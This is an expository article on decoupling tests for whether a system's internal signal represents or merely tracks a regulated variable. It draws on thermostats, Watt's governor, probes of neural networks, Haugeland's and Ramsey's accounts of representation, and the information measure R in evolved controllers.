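# Decoupling tests: does an internal signal represent a regulated variable or only track it?

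## Regulated variables, internal signals and what a probe shows

A decoupling test is an experiment to find out whether a signal inside a system represents a quantity that the system keeps steady, or only rises and falls with it. The experimenter breaks the usual link between the quantity, the system's reading of it and the signal, then watches how the signal and the system behave. Philosophers of mind drew the distinction between representing and tracking while thinking about brains and simple machines. Researchers who train neural networks now face the same problem, because they can often find a signal inside a network that follows some quantity outside it, but how much such a finding shows is disputed.

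### One room and one heater

In a room with an electric heater and a thermostat, the temperature of the room is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system acts to keep at or near a target value. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, that is the target value. A thermometer in the thermostat supplies a sensor reading, which may be late, noisy or wrong. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the target value to get the error. The error determines the action, which is the heater's output. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as an open window or a crowd of guests, is a disturbance. The heat changes the temperature, the temperature changes the reading, and the loop starts again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action reduces the error that caused it.

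An internal signal is a measurable state inside the system that is a candidate for representing the regulated variable. In the thermostat, it is the physical state that carries the reading to the heater's switch, such as the bend of a metal strip or the voltage on a wire. In a neural network, it might be the activation of one unit or a direction in the space of all the activations. A signal tracks the variable if it varies reliably with the variable because a current reading drives it. The metal strip tracks the temperature, but it may not represent it. Philosophers have debated the same question about an older machine.

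### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows when the load grows. In 1788 James Watt adapted a device from windmills to hold the speed steady. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes a valve in the steam pipe. Less steam reaches the engine, the flywheel slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again. Engine speed is the regulated variable, the valve opening is the action, a change of load is a disturbance, and the angle of the arms is the internal signal.

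The physics ties angle to speed very tightly. Write θ for the angle between arm and vertical, ω for engine speed, n for the gearing between engine and spindle, l for the length of the arm, g for gravity and r for friction at the hinge. Then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

The first term on the right pushes the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their swing. Once the arms have settled, θ is constant and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so each steady speed fast enough to lift the arms gives a different angle. With arms half a metre long and a spindle turning at engine speed, the arms settle at about 39 degrees at 48 revolutions per minute and at about 57 degrees at 57 revolutions per minute.

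Timothy van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the speed, and he offered the governor as a model of how a mind might work without representations. William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed. Both take a representation to be a state that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it, but they disagree about whether the angle of the arms does this.

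Van Gelder first argues that an explanation should appeal to representation only if doing so helps explain something, and that standard explanations of the governor never mention it. Bechtel replies that these explanations may use the idea without the word. The governor's three parts work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert speed into a form that could operate it. Anyone who explains the device to a newcomer will begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

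Van Gelder also argues that correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and says that representation also requires a user, which here is the valve. Van Gelder then denies that angle and speed even correlate, except at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind the engine and the valve responds to them while they lag. This looks like the weakest of his points. Most measuring instruments lag, and Bechtel can fairly call the lag a small misrepresentation, meaning that the state stands for a value the variable does not have. He borrows a stronger example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A detector built to warn of radiation leaks might give only false alarms, because no leak ever occurs, but its alarms would still represent leaks.

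The argument van Gelder thought deepest concerns the feedback loop. The angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment, and he held that this relationship is too "subtle and complex" for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand in for a quantity and, by doing so, help to change it. He seems right about this, since a driver's estimate of the car's speed also alters that speed. But his positive case is less secure. If "is moved by" replaced "stands in for" throughout his account of the governor, a reader could still build one from it. His case then rests on Watt's purpose in adding the arms, and it is doubtful that such a purpose turns a link in a causal chain into a representation. William Ramsey later generalized this doubt as the "job description challenge".

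### Reading the speed off the arms

A researcher might try to settle the question with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a variable from a network's internal activations. The researcher runs the network and records its activations h and the variable's true value x at each moment, then finds the weights w and constant b that bring w·h + b closest to x, usually in squared error. The researcher then tests the probe on new recordings. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in x that it predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

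Try this on the governor. For settled arms the formula above turns round into ω = (1/n)√(g/(l cos θ)), so the probe has only a smooth curve to learn, and over the narrow band of speeds in which a governed engine runs a straight line does nearly as well. Swinging arms spoil the fit a little. But a more flexible probe that also receives the arms' velocity and acceleration can recover the speed during the swing as well, because the equation of motion, solved for ω, gives

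n²ω² = (d²θ/dt² + r dθ/dt + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ).

The score would be close to 1, but neither philosopher would have to change his position. The result would somewhat weaken van Gelder's point about lag, because any information about the speed that the lag hides can be recovered from the motion of the arms. It would not affect his other arguments. It would not support Bechtel's position either, because he granted from the start that correlation is not enough.

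Bechtel does allow that covariation helps researchers discover representations. His example is a 1959 study in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their field of view. Researchers call these cells bug detectors because the frog then responds in a way suited to catching bugs. Similarly, a probe identifies a candidate signal, but researchers still have to find out how the system uses it.

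### Two difficulties peculiar to regulation

Regulated variables are also hard to probe because a system that regulates well keeps its variable almost constant, which leaves the probe little variation to predict.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, quantified this with a simulated controller defined by two equations. The action changes at a rate of k × (target value − variable), and the variable is the sum of the action and the disturbance. Kennaway held the target value at zero and set k to 100. The controller therefore corrected an error in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance drifted at random over about a second. In a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the error.

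Suppose a thermostat does equally well in a room whose temperature would have a standard deviation of 4 degrees without regulation. With regulation, the standard deviation is about 0.17 degrees. If the internal signal equals the temperature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the best linear probe has a score of σ²/(σ² + 0.2²), where σ is the standard deviation of the temperature. The score is 0.998 in the unregulated room and 0.43 in the regulated one, although the signal is equally accurate in both. In the regulated room, a researcher could use the probe to tell whether the temperature is above or below its average about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A low score on a well-regulated variable is therefore weak evidence that the signal fails to track it.

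The other difficulty is that a controller's action can be almost uncorrelated with the variable it senses. In Kennaway's run, the action had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable, the only changing quantity the controller senses, and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it does not sense. Both figures follow from the equations. The variable is the action plus the disturbance, and it hardly moves, so the action must be nearly the negative of the disturbance. Since the target value is zero, the variable is proportional to the action's rate of change. A quantity that stays within bounds rises through any level about as often as it falls through it, so over a long run it has no correlation with its own rate of change.

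A linear probe on the internal state that sets this controller's action will predict the disturbance almost perfectly and the regulated variable not at all. This does not show that the controller represents the weather. Kennaway gives the example of a candle beside a room thermostat. The furnace burns lower whenever the candle is there, so an observer who doesn't know about the thermostat might look for a candle sensor in the furnace. The furnace has no such sensor, and the thermostat responds to heat from a candle in the same way as heat from a crowd or a warm day.

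The psychologist Richard Marken gives the reason in two approximations. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, he writes that a working control system keeps its perceived variable about equal to the target value, and its action about equal to the target value minus d/F, where d is the disturbance and F is the effect of a unit of action on the variable. F is a property of the system's surroundings. If a kilowatt of heating warms a room by 5 degrees, any good thermostat will respond to a cold spell that would cool the room by 10 degrees by drawing 2 more kilowatts, whatever its internal design. Marken's online MindReadings demonstration *Behavioral Illusion* is named after the mistake of treating this relation between disturbance and action as a fact about the system.

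Varying the target value does not show which quantity a probe is reading. When Kennaway varied the target, the regulated variable followed it with a correlation of 0.998, so a probe that seemed to read the variable, such as the temperature, might equally have been reading the target, such as the thermostat setting.

### Finding the regulated variable

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which variable the system regulates. A thermostat's label may be enough to identify it, but for an animal or a trained network the experimenter has to find out. Observation alone is not enough, since a variable may hold steady only because nothing is disturbing it. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory (the view that organisms act to control what they perceive), proposed the test for the controlled variable, where "controlled" means "regulated". The experimenter picks a candidate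 variable, works out how far a given disturbance should move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as expected, the system is not regulating it. If it moves much less, something may be opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for the action responsible.

That last step is needed because a variable can also stay still when nothing is regulating it, as when an object is nailed in place. The disturbance also has to be one the system can counter. Kennaway points out that a disturbance too strong or too fast for the controller will move even a regulated variable, and the test will then miss it.

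In Marken's cursor-tracking task, *Nature of Control* on MindReadings, a person uses a mouse to keep one line on a screen, the cursor, directly under another, the target line. A hidden disturbance keeps pushing the cursor sideways, so the cursor's position depends on both the mouse and the disturbance. Skilled players show the same pattern as Kennaway's simulation. The correlation between cursor and mouse usually lies between −0.2 and 0.2, while the correlation between mouse and disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99, even though players see only the combined effect of the two. The program also divides the variation the cursor would have shown without control by the variation it did show. A ratio of 1 means no control, and a large ratio means good control. The ratio stays large even if the player decides to hold the cursor an inch to the right of the target line, so the experimenter can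 detect regulation without knowing the target value.

Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* describes a companion program that has to identify which of three cartoon characters a player is controlling. One mouse moves all three at once, and the player secretly picks one to steer around a stream of doughnuts. An onlooker cannot tell which. The computer applies a different disturbance to each character and correlates each one's movements with its own disturbance. The character with the lowest correlation is the one the player is steering, because the player cancels the disturbance to that character but not the disturbances to the other two.

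*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) states the general rule that a disturbance provides no information for choosing between two candidate models if both respond to it identically. Suppose a target moves up and down at one side of a screen and a person keeps a cursor level with it at the other. The person may be regulating the vertical gap between them or the slope of an imagined line joining them. Moving the target up disturbs both. Moving it further to the side changes the slope for a given gap but not the gap itself, so only this kind of disturbance can separate the two candidates. The instructions a person receives don't settle which variable they regulate either. In Marken's *Just Following Instructions*, people seem to control the size of a disk on the screen, but when the disks around it vary, their responses show that they were controlling the relation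 between the disk and its surroundings. A probe trained on the disk's size would therefore have tested for the wrong variable.

Powers's test does not examine the internal signal, even when the result is clear. The thermostat passes the test for temperature at its sensor, the governor for engine speed, and the person with the mouse for the position of the cursor. But if the governor's spindle is disconnected from the flywheel while the engine is running, the arms sink, the valve opens wide and the engine races. The arms' angle followed the engine's speed only while the flywheel drove the spindle. A person whose screen went dark for a second might do better, and so might a trained network. When the current reading is missing or false, does the internal signal still stand in for the regulated variable in guiding the action, or does it only follow the reading?

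## The stand-in criterion and the job description challenge

The philosopher John Haugeland built an account of representation around the missing reading. In *Representational Genera* (1991) he considers a system that has to adjust its behaviour to its surroundings as it goes along. If a feature of the surroundings gives the system a signal whenever an adjustment is due, that signal can guide the behaviour, and the system has no need to represent the feature. Haugeland's example is a plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun, since the sun itself guides the turning. Representation becomes necessary when the signal sometimes fails. He sets three conditions:

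1. The system coordinates its behaviour with features that are not always present to it through some signal.
2. When such a feature is absent, something else stands in for it and guides the behaviour in its place.
3. That something else belongs to a wider scheme, so that different states can stand in for different conditions in a systematic way.

A plain thermostat fails the second condition because nothing inside it takes over if its thermometer comes loose. A thermostat that switches to half power whenever the thermometer fails meets the second condition but not the third, because its one fallback setting is the same for a room at 17 degrees and a room at 21. To pass, the device would need a state that could take different values for different temperatures while the thermometer was not working, and that set the heater accordingly. More generally, under the stand-in criterion, an internal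 signal represents a regulated variable only if the system can use it in place of the variable when no current reading is available.

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, used the idea against researchers who had begun to explain behaviour without representations. Some of these researchers built insect-like robots, and others, like van Gelder, wrote equations for a whole system. Clark and Toribio granted that such explanations might work for some behaviour, but argued that other problems are "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. Planning a holiday is a clear case, but Clark and Toribio also include tracking something that has gone out of sight. Others involve things that are abstract, meaning that their instances have little in common physically. A thief who takes whatever is valuable has to respond in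 the same way to a ring, a painting and a stamp album. Clark later argued that it is hard to see how a system could do this without first mapping such different inputs to a common inner state. Regulation can raise both kinds of problem. The temperature of a room is absent when the thermometer fails, and the comfort of the people in it is abstract, since it depends on temperature, humidity and draughts together.

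Andy Clark and Rick Grush asked for more in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). They reserved full-blooded representation for inner states whose role is to serve as surrogates for something outside, and which can run without their usual input. Their model case is the control of movement. Feedback from a moving arm reaches the brain late, so a circuit in the brain might use a copy of the command to the arm to predict the feedback, which would let the brain correct the reach before the real feedback arrives. If a thermostat simply held its last reading when the thermometer failed, the held value would guide the heater for a while and would depend on what that reading was, so it would arguably meet all three of Haugeland's conditions. But the held value doesn't run, so it would stay at 20 degrees if the room cooled from 20 to 15, whereas a surrogate in Clark and Grush's sense would fall as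 the room cooled.

### Ramsey's challenge

Ramsey (2007) argued in *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, that any theory of representation has to describe the job a representation does, as Haugeland's conditions do. Anyone who calls a state inside a brain or a network a representation has to explain, in causal or computational terms, what the state does there that makes it function as one. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organ is a pump and, when a colleague asks how it pumps, replies that it absorbs a chemical. Sponges absorb too, so the reply doesn't explain what makes the structure a pump.

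What gives a representation its content is a separate question from what makes it function as a representation. A compass needle designates north because it reliably lines up with magnetic north, but it functions as a representation by informing a traveller about direction. Someone could understand the alignment perfectly without knowing how the compass does this. A high probe score establishes only that an internal signal reliably lines up with a variable, and a brain or network has nobody inside it to read that signal as the traveller reads the compass.

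The challenge is easy to meet in trivial ways. One can describe any system in representational terms, even a rock, by saying that it believes it should stay still. Definitions also tend to be too broad. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that one thing designates another, relative to a process, if the process takes the first thing as input and then behaves in a way that depends on the second. Ramsey points out that digestion fits this definition when it takes in a beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what the drinker has already eaten, even though the beer does not designate the earlier meal.

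An answer is too liberal, like Newell's, if so many things do the job it describes that representations turn up everywhere. An answer can also be too strict. Here Ramsey worries about accounts that keep the full richness of representation by leaving part of it unexplained, for instance by assuming an inner interpreter who reads the signal. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, adds the worry that a job might be too demanding for states that scientists usefully treat as representations.

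Ramsey thinks many theories of the brain are too liberal because they count receptors as representations. A receptor is a state that some condition reliably triggers, such as the firing of a cell in the visual cortex when an edge at a certain angle comes into view. But the immune system responds reliably to infections, and a gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, and we don't need to say that either represents anything. If reliable response were enough, the claim that minds use representations would amount only to what Ramsey, in a passage that Ward quotes, calls the "remarkably boring thesis" that some of their states have specific triggers. Ramsey calls such states causal mediators because they only pass an effect along from input to output.

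The philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to strengthen the notion by arguing that a state represents a condition if it gained its control over behaviour because it indicates that condition. Morgan (2013) recounts Ramsey's reply in *Representations gone mental*. Someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day, deliberately using the way its shadow depends on the sun. The tree keeps the gardener cool without informing anyone where the sun is. The gardener could also use the shadow as a sundial, and then it would represent something. So a system can exploit a reliable dependence, and even acquire a state because of it, without using the state as a representation. By this standard, the metal strip in a thermostat looks like a receptor.

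Ramsey's own answer to the challenge is that a representation is part of an inner model whose structure matches the structure of something outside. In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), Nico Orlandi answers instead that a representation is a state that guides performance and can occur when the thing it represents is absent.

### What comes apart from what

Orlandi treats decoupling as the mark of representation, but philosophers have used the word for several different kinds of separation. Ward sorts these by which two things are separated, drawing on proposals by Orlandi, Tyler Burge, Kim Sterelny, Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein, Grush, Carolyn Price and Ansgar Beckermann. The table gives an example of each kind, using a heated room.

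| What comes apart | Proposal | Example in a heated room |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus and a state of the system | Burge; Orlandi | The internal signal stays accurate after the thermometer fails |
| The stimulus and the action | Sterelny | The same reading turns the heater on by day and leaves it off at night |
| The state of the world and the action | Martínez and Klein | The room is at 18 degrees on two occasions, and the heater comes on only once |
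| The controller and the real environment | Grush | The controller runs on an inner model of the room |
| A behaviour and its function | Price | A burst of heat warms the room one day and dries a damp wall the next |
| A state of the system and its behaviour | Beckermann | The same signal starts the heater one day and closes a vent the next |

Ward notes that Sterelny and Price arguably have more than one break in mind. Ward's own account concerns states that direct behaviour and is closest to Beckermann's.

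To test an internal signal, an experimenter has to break its link with the stimulus. A break between stimulus and action is much less informative. Some philosophers take such a break as a sign that a system has a representational mind, but Ward replies that even if they are right, it does not show which of the system's states are representations. It also seems easy to achieve, since a thermostat with day and night settings already responds to the same reading of 18 degrees in two different ways.

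Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) is mainly concerned with stimuli that vary rather than disappear. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent something as the same even when its effects on the senses differ a good deal. A man 1.8 metres tall fills about 20 degrees of the visual field at 5 metres and about 10 degrees at 10 metres, but he does not look half as tall, because the visual system takes the distance into account. Burge finds similar constancies for shape, distance, motion and colour, and uses them to separate perception, which represents the world, from the mere registration of what reaches the senses. He thinks constancies are roughly necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation, but he declines to treat them as an independent criterion.

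A thermostat could have something similar. Suppose its thermometer hangs on an outside wall and reads 0.8 times the room temperature plus 0.2 times the wall temperature. In a room at 20 degrees, it reads 17 when the wall is at 5 degrees and 19 when the wall is at 15. A controller with a second sensor in the wall can correct for the wall's effect, so that its internal signal is 20 in both cases. To test for this, an experimenter keeps the room temperature constant, changes the reading, and checks that the signal doesn't change. A stuck signal would also pass this test, so the experimenter must also change the room temperature while keeping the reading constant. If the room and wall are both at 17 degrees, the thermometer reads 17, as it did when the room was at 20 and the wall at 5, but the signal should now be 3 degrees lower.

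The criterion depends on how different two stimuli must be to count as distinct. Ward points out that if an object seen from a millimetre further away counts as a new stimulus, then even the earliest sensory states respond alike to different stimuli, and all of them count as representations. Ward suggests two solutions to the parallel problem about behaviours. Researchers might decide which differences count based on the purpose of their explanation, although a state would then be a representation only relative to that purpose. Or they might count a difference only if the part of the system that uses the state treats it as one, which risks being circular. The first is at least workable for experimenters, as long as they decide which differences count before seeing the results.

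Normally nothing breaks the link between a signal and its reading. A controller's thermometer might work for years, but the controller's signal would still be decouplable if it could keep its role should the thermometer fail. Ward requires only that the signal could do this. A brain state that always makes the hand grasp in the same way can meet the requirement if it would produce a different movement after the person lost a finger. If representation required actual decoupling, an experimenter could search old recordings for moments when the reading dropped out and see what the signal did. Because decouplability concerns what would happen if the link broke, recordings of normal operation cannot refute it, and the experimenter has to break the link. One success shows that the signal can survive a break of that kind. A failure is weaker evidence, because the gap may have been too long or too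 unlike anything the system had met before.

The word "could" must also be limited to what the system can do in changed circumstances with its existing mechanism. Otherwise, the claim would be true of any thermostat, because an engineer could add a memory and a model of the room that let it work without its thermometer. For a trained network, this limit means freezing the weights, because a network that keeps learning during the test may acquire the ability being tested.

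### Objections and replies

Someone who looks at a mug on a desk seems to represent the mug, although it is in plain view and nothing is standing in for it. One reply is that the percept is decouplable, meaning that it could persist without input from the mug. If the lights went out, the person could still reach for the mug, and whatever guided the hand in the dark was presumably there a second earlier. On this view, the percept can be decouplable even if the lights never go out, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. But we can imagine someone whose visual states vanished the instant the light failed. While the light was on, that person would surely see the mug as well as anyone. A defender can appeal to constancy instead, since even this person's percept would stay the same as the head moved and the image of the mug changed. But constancy doesn't require the percept to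 persist when input from the mug stops. It seems better to treat persistence through a gap in input as evidence that a signal represents, without requiring that every representation be capable of it.

Cao and Warren (2025) object to the slogan that representations "stand in for" things, which they consider either false or uninformative. The mug suggests how this dilemma might arise. The slogan does not fit the percept of the mug if "standing in" means substituting for something missing, and otherwise it seems to mean only that the percept represents the mug. They would rather tie the role of representations to the role that the deliverances of perception play in cognition. An experimenter can make the slogan informative by specifying that a signal stands in for a variable when the system uses the signal in place of the variable while it has no current reading of it. The charge of falsehood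 still applies to anyone who offers this as a definition of all representation. Cao and Warren's alternative also suggests something to measure. If a signal plays the same role in the dark that perception plays in the light, then whatever reads the signal in the light should be able to keep reading it in the dark without itself changing.

Morgan finds two meanings in the phrase "stand-in". For Clark, a stand-in is something the system can use in the absence of the thing it stands for. For Ramsey, it is something with the same structure as that thing, which may be present all along, as when a walker checks a map against the landmarks in view. Ramsey's own example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which steers the car around an S-shaped road. Morgan argues that if the groove is a representation, then receptors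 are too. The shadow of a 10-metre tree is 10 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and about 17 metres long at 30 degrees, so the order of the shadow's lengths corresponds to the order of the sun's heights. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip corresponds to the temperature in the same way. An oil light on a dashboard has only two states, but it differs from a fuel gauge only in being coarser. If shared structure makes the groove a representation, it is hard to see why the metal strip is not one.

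One way to separate them would be to require that a stand-in be decouplable. Morgan thinks this fails because some plants would meet the requirement. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and its internal clock can sustain this for several days without sunlight, even though Haugeland had offered leaves that follow the sun as a case where nothing needs representing. Morgan concludes that decouplability cannot be what makes a representation mental.

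That seems right, but it does little to undermine the use of decoupling tests on regulators, which need not have minds. Ramsey himself agreed, in correspondence with Morgan, that plant clocks might count as representations. The clock should worry experimenters for a different reason, since it matches the sun's timing only because the sun is so regular. If sunrise came three hours late, a plant in the dark would turn its leaves at the old time. A signal that merely repeats a familiar pattern will pass any test in which the hidden variable follows that pattern.

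Morgan also replies to the tree example with the case of the fruit fly, which has neurons that respond to temperature and keep it away from extreme heat. This use is compatible with the neurons also informing the fly where the heat is. Ramsey has shown at most that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, proposes that a detector is a mental representation if it works within a system that produces intelligent behaviour, if it contributes to that behaviour through its capacity to track the thing the behaviour concerns, and if its role depends on distinctively cognitive processes. One such process is backpropagation, in which a network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. The edge detectors of the visual cortex help a person see a table but are not tied to a fixed response, since the person may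 then put a coffee cup on the table or push it against the door to keep out an intruder.

Rupert adds that a scientific idea can have common ingredients without being discredited. DNA transcription involves electrostatic forces, which act almost everywhere, and biologists do not give up the notion of transcription on that account. This is a good argument against anyone who rejects receptors only because reliable dependence is common. But as Rupert acknowledges, Ramsey also objects that the dependence plays the same role in the brain as in the gun. Rupert answers with conditions on the surrounding system, which may be too easy for networks to meet. Since backpropagation shapes most trained networks, a signal in a network that regulated a room might come close to qualifying before anyone had looked at what it did in a gap, while the same circuit wired by hand might not. Still, the two camps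 are closer than they look, because Rupert includes use as a stand-in among the ordinary marks of representation and notes that some visual detectors also work in imagination, when there is nothing to detect.

*Representation Re-construed* attributes the difference to the observer. On this account, scientists call a receptor a representation when they see the system it belongs to as an organism with goals and behaviour that promotes them. This explains why people readily say that cells in a frog's visual system represent flies but do not say that a firing pin represents the trigger, and why they hesitate over Herbert, a robot that wandered round an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans. The account is plausible as a description of how scientists talk. But two observers could disagree about whether a network has goals, and no measurement of its signals would settle the disagreement.

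Anti-representationalists think the stand-in criterion concedes too much to representation. In *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), Anthony Chemero goes through supposedly representation-hungry tasks case by case and points to models that handle them without representations, including one of imagined action. Degenaar and Myin make a more general argument in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, using the example of a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to get through her hallway. After someone removes the sideboard, she walks the same curve in the dark. They argue that if she did not represent the sideboard while it was there, its removal cannot have given her a representation of it, because she may be doing exactly what she did before.

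Degenaar and Myin treat visual imagery in the same way. Many researchers hold that imagining something partly involves re-enacting the perception of it, and people who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it. If seeing does not involve representations, then partly re-enacting it need not involve them either. So for Degenaar and Myin, the absence of a thing does not by itself show that people need representations to deal with it, because that depends on whether they need representations to deal with what is in front of them.

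The sideboard case should worry anyone who designs a decoupling test, because behaviour that stays the same in the dark may be only habit. But the case is easily changed so that habit gives the wrong answer. Suppose the woman watches two men move the sideboard a metre to the left, and then the lights fail. If she now takes a path round its new position that she has never walked before, something in her has retained that position. Degenaar and Myin could answer that she is still responding to the sideboard, only after a delay, and perhaps "responding" is a fair word for it. But once an experimenter has found a state in her that carries the sideboard's position and guides her steps, any explanation of her path will have to mention that state, and it is unclear what anyone gains by denying that it stands in for the sideboard. The dispute continues. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry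 challenge*, observes that attempts to explain these tasks without representations have failed to convince representationalists, and looks for a different way of handling the challenge.

### What an experiment has to do

To apply the criterion to a network, an experimenter has to choose the regulated variable, the candidate signal and the method of reading that signal before making the break. A probe trained on data collected during the break might pick up some other trace of the variable that the network doesn't use. The break also has to be complete. If the thermometer fails but a second sensor in the wall still works, the signal may only be tracking the second sensor.

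During the gap, the variable has to change in a way that a held reading, a habit or a clock would get wrong. The system also needs some means of working out the change. For example, if each kilowatt of heating warms a room by 5 degrees, the experimenter could start two runs from the same last reading, fix the heater at 2 kilowatts in one and 3 in the other, and let the controller receive the heater's setting. The final temperatures will differ by 5 degrees. A held reading would give the same signal in both runs, while a stand-in would give signals about 5 degrees apart. A stand-in's signal should also change gradually, as the room's temperature does, whereas a mere copy of the heater's setting would jump at once.

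The signal also has to guide the controller's action. When the controller regains control of the heater, still without a thermometer, its action should suit the hidden temperature, and changing the signal alone should change the action. Otherwise the signal may be a by-product with no effect on control. The signal must also be able to misrepresent the temperature. Ramsey remarks that if a state could not misrepresent, nobody would think it was playing a representational role. If the experimenter tells the controller that the heater is set to 3 kilowatts while it runs at 2, the signal should end up about 5 degrees too high, and the controller should then heat the room too little.

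Researchers should run the same procedure on systems whose status is less in doubt. The test is too liberal if an ordinary thermostat passes, and too strict if a person who has just seen a mug on a desk fails when the lights go out.

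## Measuring what a signal carries beyond the current sensor reading

Breaking the link between a system and its sensors takes work, so it would help if recordings of normal operation could show which internal signals do more than copy the current reading. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) proposes a measure for this, called R, which is unrelated to the R² used to score a probe. R is meant to quantify Haugeland's idea of a stand-in, in bits.

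### Entropy, mutual information and R

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value before it is measured. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely doors has 2 bits. Entropy is lower when the outcomes are not equally likely. If it rains on one day in ten, the entropy of "rain or no rain" is only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "no rain" will usually be right. In symbols, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum is over all possible values of X.

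The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. A signal that always matches a fair coin carries 1 bit about it. A signal that matches it nine times in ten carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and an unrelated signal carries none. Mutual information picks up any kind of dependence, whereas a linear probe finds only what a straight line can fit.

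Now let E be the state of the environment, S the current sensor readings and M the internal states. Then

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

The first term is what an observer who sees only the current readings doesn't know about the environment. The second is what the observer still doesn't know after also seeing the internal states. Marstaller and colleagues wanted their measure to give a digital camera a score of zero. The camera's internal states may match the scene in millions of pixels, but they depend entirely on the light currently reaching the chip, so they add nothing to S.

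Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". This is a little misleading, because the calculation uses recordings made with the sensors working and subtracts what they show. If a thermometer is perfectly accurate, H(E|S) is zero for the temperature, and so is R, even if the thermostat contains a complete model of the room that would take over if the thermometer failed. We can therefore learn little from a score of zero when a system's sensors leave nothing out.

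A signal can also get a positive score just because the controller remembers one old reading. Suppose a room's temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the thermometer's random error has the same standard deviation, and the controller averages the current reading with one from a minute earlier. The average estimates the temperature more accurately than the current reading does, and R is about 0.29 bits.

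### Evolving controllers to catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tried the measure on controllers they evolved in a simulation. The world is 20 squares wide and 20 high, and its left and right edges join. A block falls one row per step and drifts one square sideways, always in the same direction. An agent on the bottom row has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-square blind spot in the middle, so five of the eight patterns it can see do not reveal the block's size. No single pattern reveals which way the block is drifting. To do well, the agent has to compare what it sees at two or more moments.

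Each controller had 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes. One kind of controller was a neural network, in which each node receives a weighted sum of other nodes' activity and evolution can change both the wiring and the weights. The other was a "Markov brain", in which logic gates connect nodes that are either on or off. There were 200 runs for each kind, each starting with 100 random controllers and lasting 10,000 generations. In every generation, each controller faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and drift, and more successful controllers left more offspring, with mutations.

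Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did, though the best made 77 of the 80 decisions correctly and the networks were still improving when the runs ended.

To calculate R, the experimenters described the world by four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right of the agent, whether it was large or small, and which way it was drifting. The sensor reading already determines the first, so R could be at most 3 bits. R rose over the generations in both kinds of controller, and rose further in Markov brains. Among the Markov brains at the end of the 200 runs, R correlated with fitness at 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

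Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks form memories less easily because they can only compute with weighted sums. That may be right, but the way they measured R offers another explanation. They turned each node's graded activity into a 0 or a 1 before calculating R. They argue that this cannot bias the result, but their argument holds only when the steps are very fine, and one bit per node is as coarse as possible. Coarsening a signal can reduce the information it carries but never increase it. If a network stored the block's drift as the difference between an activity of 0.2 and one of 0.8, the calculation would have missed it. The best networks must have stored something, since they made 77 of 80 decisions correctly in a task that requires memory.

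There is also no general reason for R to rise with fitness. Schossau and colleagues point out that one agent might carry information about an approaching threat but fail to respond, while another might do well using only its sensors.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, studied smaller controllers in an easier version of the task, where they had to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced perfect controllers, some with only two internal nodes. Albantakis notes that the larger controllers of the earlier experiment reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, and infers that the agents do not seem to need much information about the world beyond their sensor readings.

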